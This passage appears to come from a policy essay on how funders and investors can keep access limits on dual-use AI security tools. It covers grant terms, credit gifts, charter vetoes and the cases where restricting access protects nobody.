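A company that has built a model can sell it to one more customer at little extra cost, and other people would bear most of the harm from a leak. Grants do not remove this incentive to widen access and may only postpone it. After the AI Cyber Challenge, the three winning teams told CyberScoop that they would put most of their prize money into further development or look for ways to commercialise their systems.

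Access limits can loosen considerably within a few months. Between April and August 2026, Anthropic went from admitting a small chosen group to selling Mythos scans to any company on its Enterprise plan, at the plan's ordinary usage rates. Anthropic attributed the change to better safeguards and a safer product. Those are good reasons, and a funder should want wider access to a safe product. But the change also coincided with a commercial opportunity, and an outsider cannot tell how much safety and commercial interest each contributed to it.

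In February, OpenAI also justified moving quickly by predicting that many capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. The prediction was right, but a developer can make this argument at any time, even months before a real substitute exists. To guard against this, a grant agreement can require written evidence before each expansion of access, such as a test in which a public model matches the restricted one.

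Gifts of credits put a subtler pressure on the teams that receive them. OpenAI's first $10 million for 2026 and Anthropic's $35 million came as credits for their own models, and the early recipients OpenAI named included the security companies Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits. Credits let a team start work at once, but they tie its tools to the donor's product, and when the credits run out, the team must find paying customers or another grant. An independent funder that gives cash lets the team choose its model and change it later.

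A grant-maker can enforce only what it wrote into the agreement. It can withhold remaining payments, demand repayment if the terms allow, and use any rights it holds over the code or weights. A court might order a company not to release a model, but only if the grant-maker learns of the plan in time. After the last payment, a grant-maker without continuing rights has little leverage beyond its reputation.

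Shareholders with a small stake can vote and ask questions, but they cannot decide who gets access. An investor has the most influence before investing, when it can negotiate a veto over selling the weights or widening access. Writing the access limit into the company's charter protects it further, because changing the charter usually takes a shareholder vote. Later investors may still demand that the company remove such terms before they invest.

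Investors profit when a company finds more customers, so an investor who holds a veto over access may have a financial reason not to use it. A nonprofit that owns no shares in the company would be a better holder. For the same reason, a foundation that both makes grants and invests should leave the access decision to people it does not evaluate on financial returns.

### When the criterion should not decide

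If attackers can already get an equivalent tool, restricting the new one protects nobody. The funder should then choose the project that helps the most defenders for the money, which will often be an open one. A substitute counts as equivalent only if it matches the new tool at the task in question and is available to the attackers the funder is worried about.

Access also matters little when a tool would hardly help an attacker. Besides air cleaning, Moulange cites microbial forensics, which can show whether someone engineered a pathogen and sometimes which laboratory it came from. He argues that such tools deter attackers and give them no advantage. He is nearly right, but a full copy of a detector carries the same risk as a copy of the rules for screening DNA orders. A project could keep a few detection rules closed while publishing its methods and leaving its results open to everyone.

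The criterion is also a poor guide when the most important defenders cannot be admitted, or lack the staff to use a tool however they get it. A funder who sees only the list of approved users could wrongly assume that a secure programme is also useful.

Such defenders may gain more from finished patches or money for staff. In 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from technology companies and other organisations for open-source security, partly to help maintainers handle the growing number of AI-generated reports. A funder can support this work without deciding who should have a dangerous model, and each flaw that maintainers fix leaves attackers one fewer to use, whatever tools they have.
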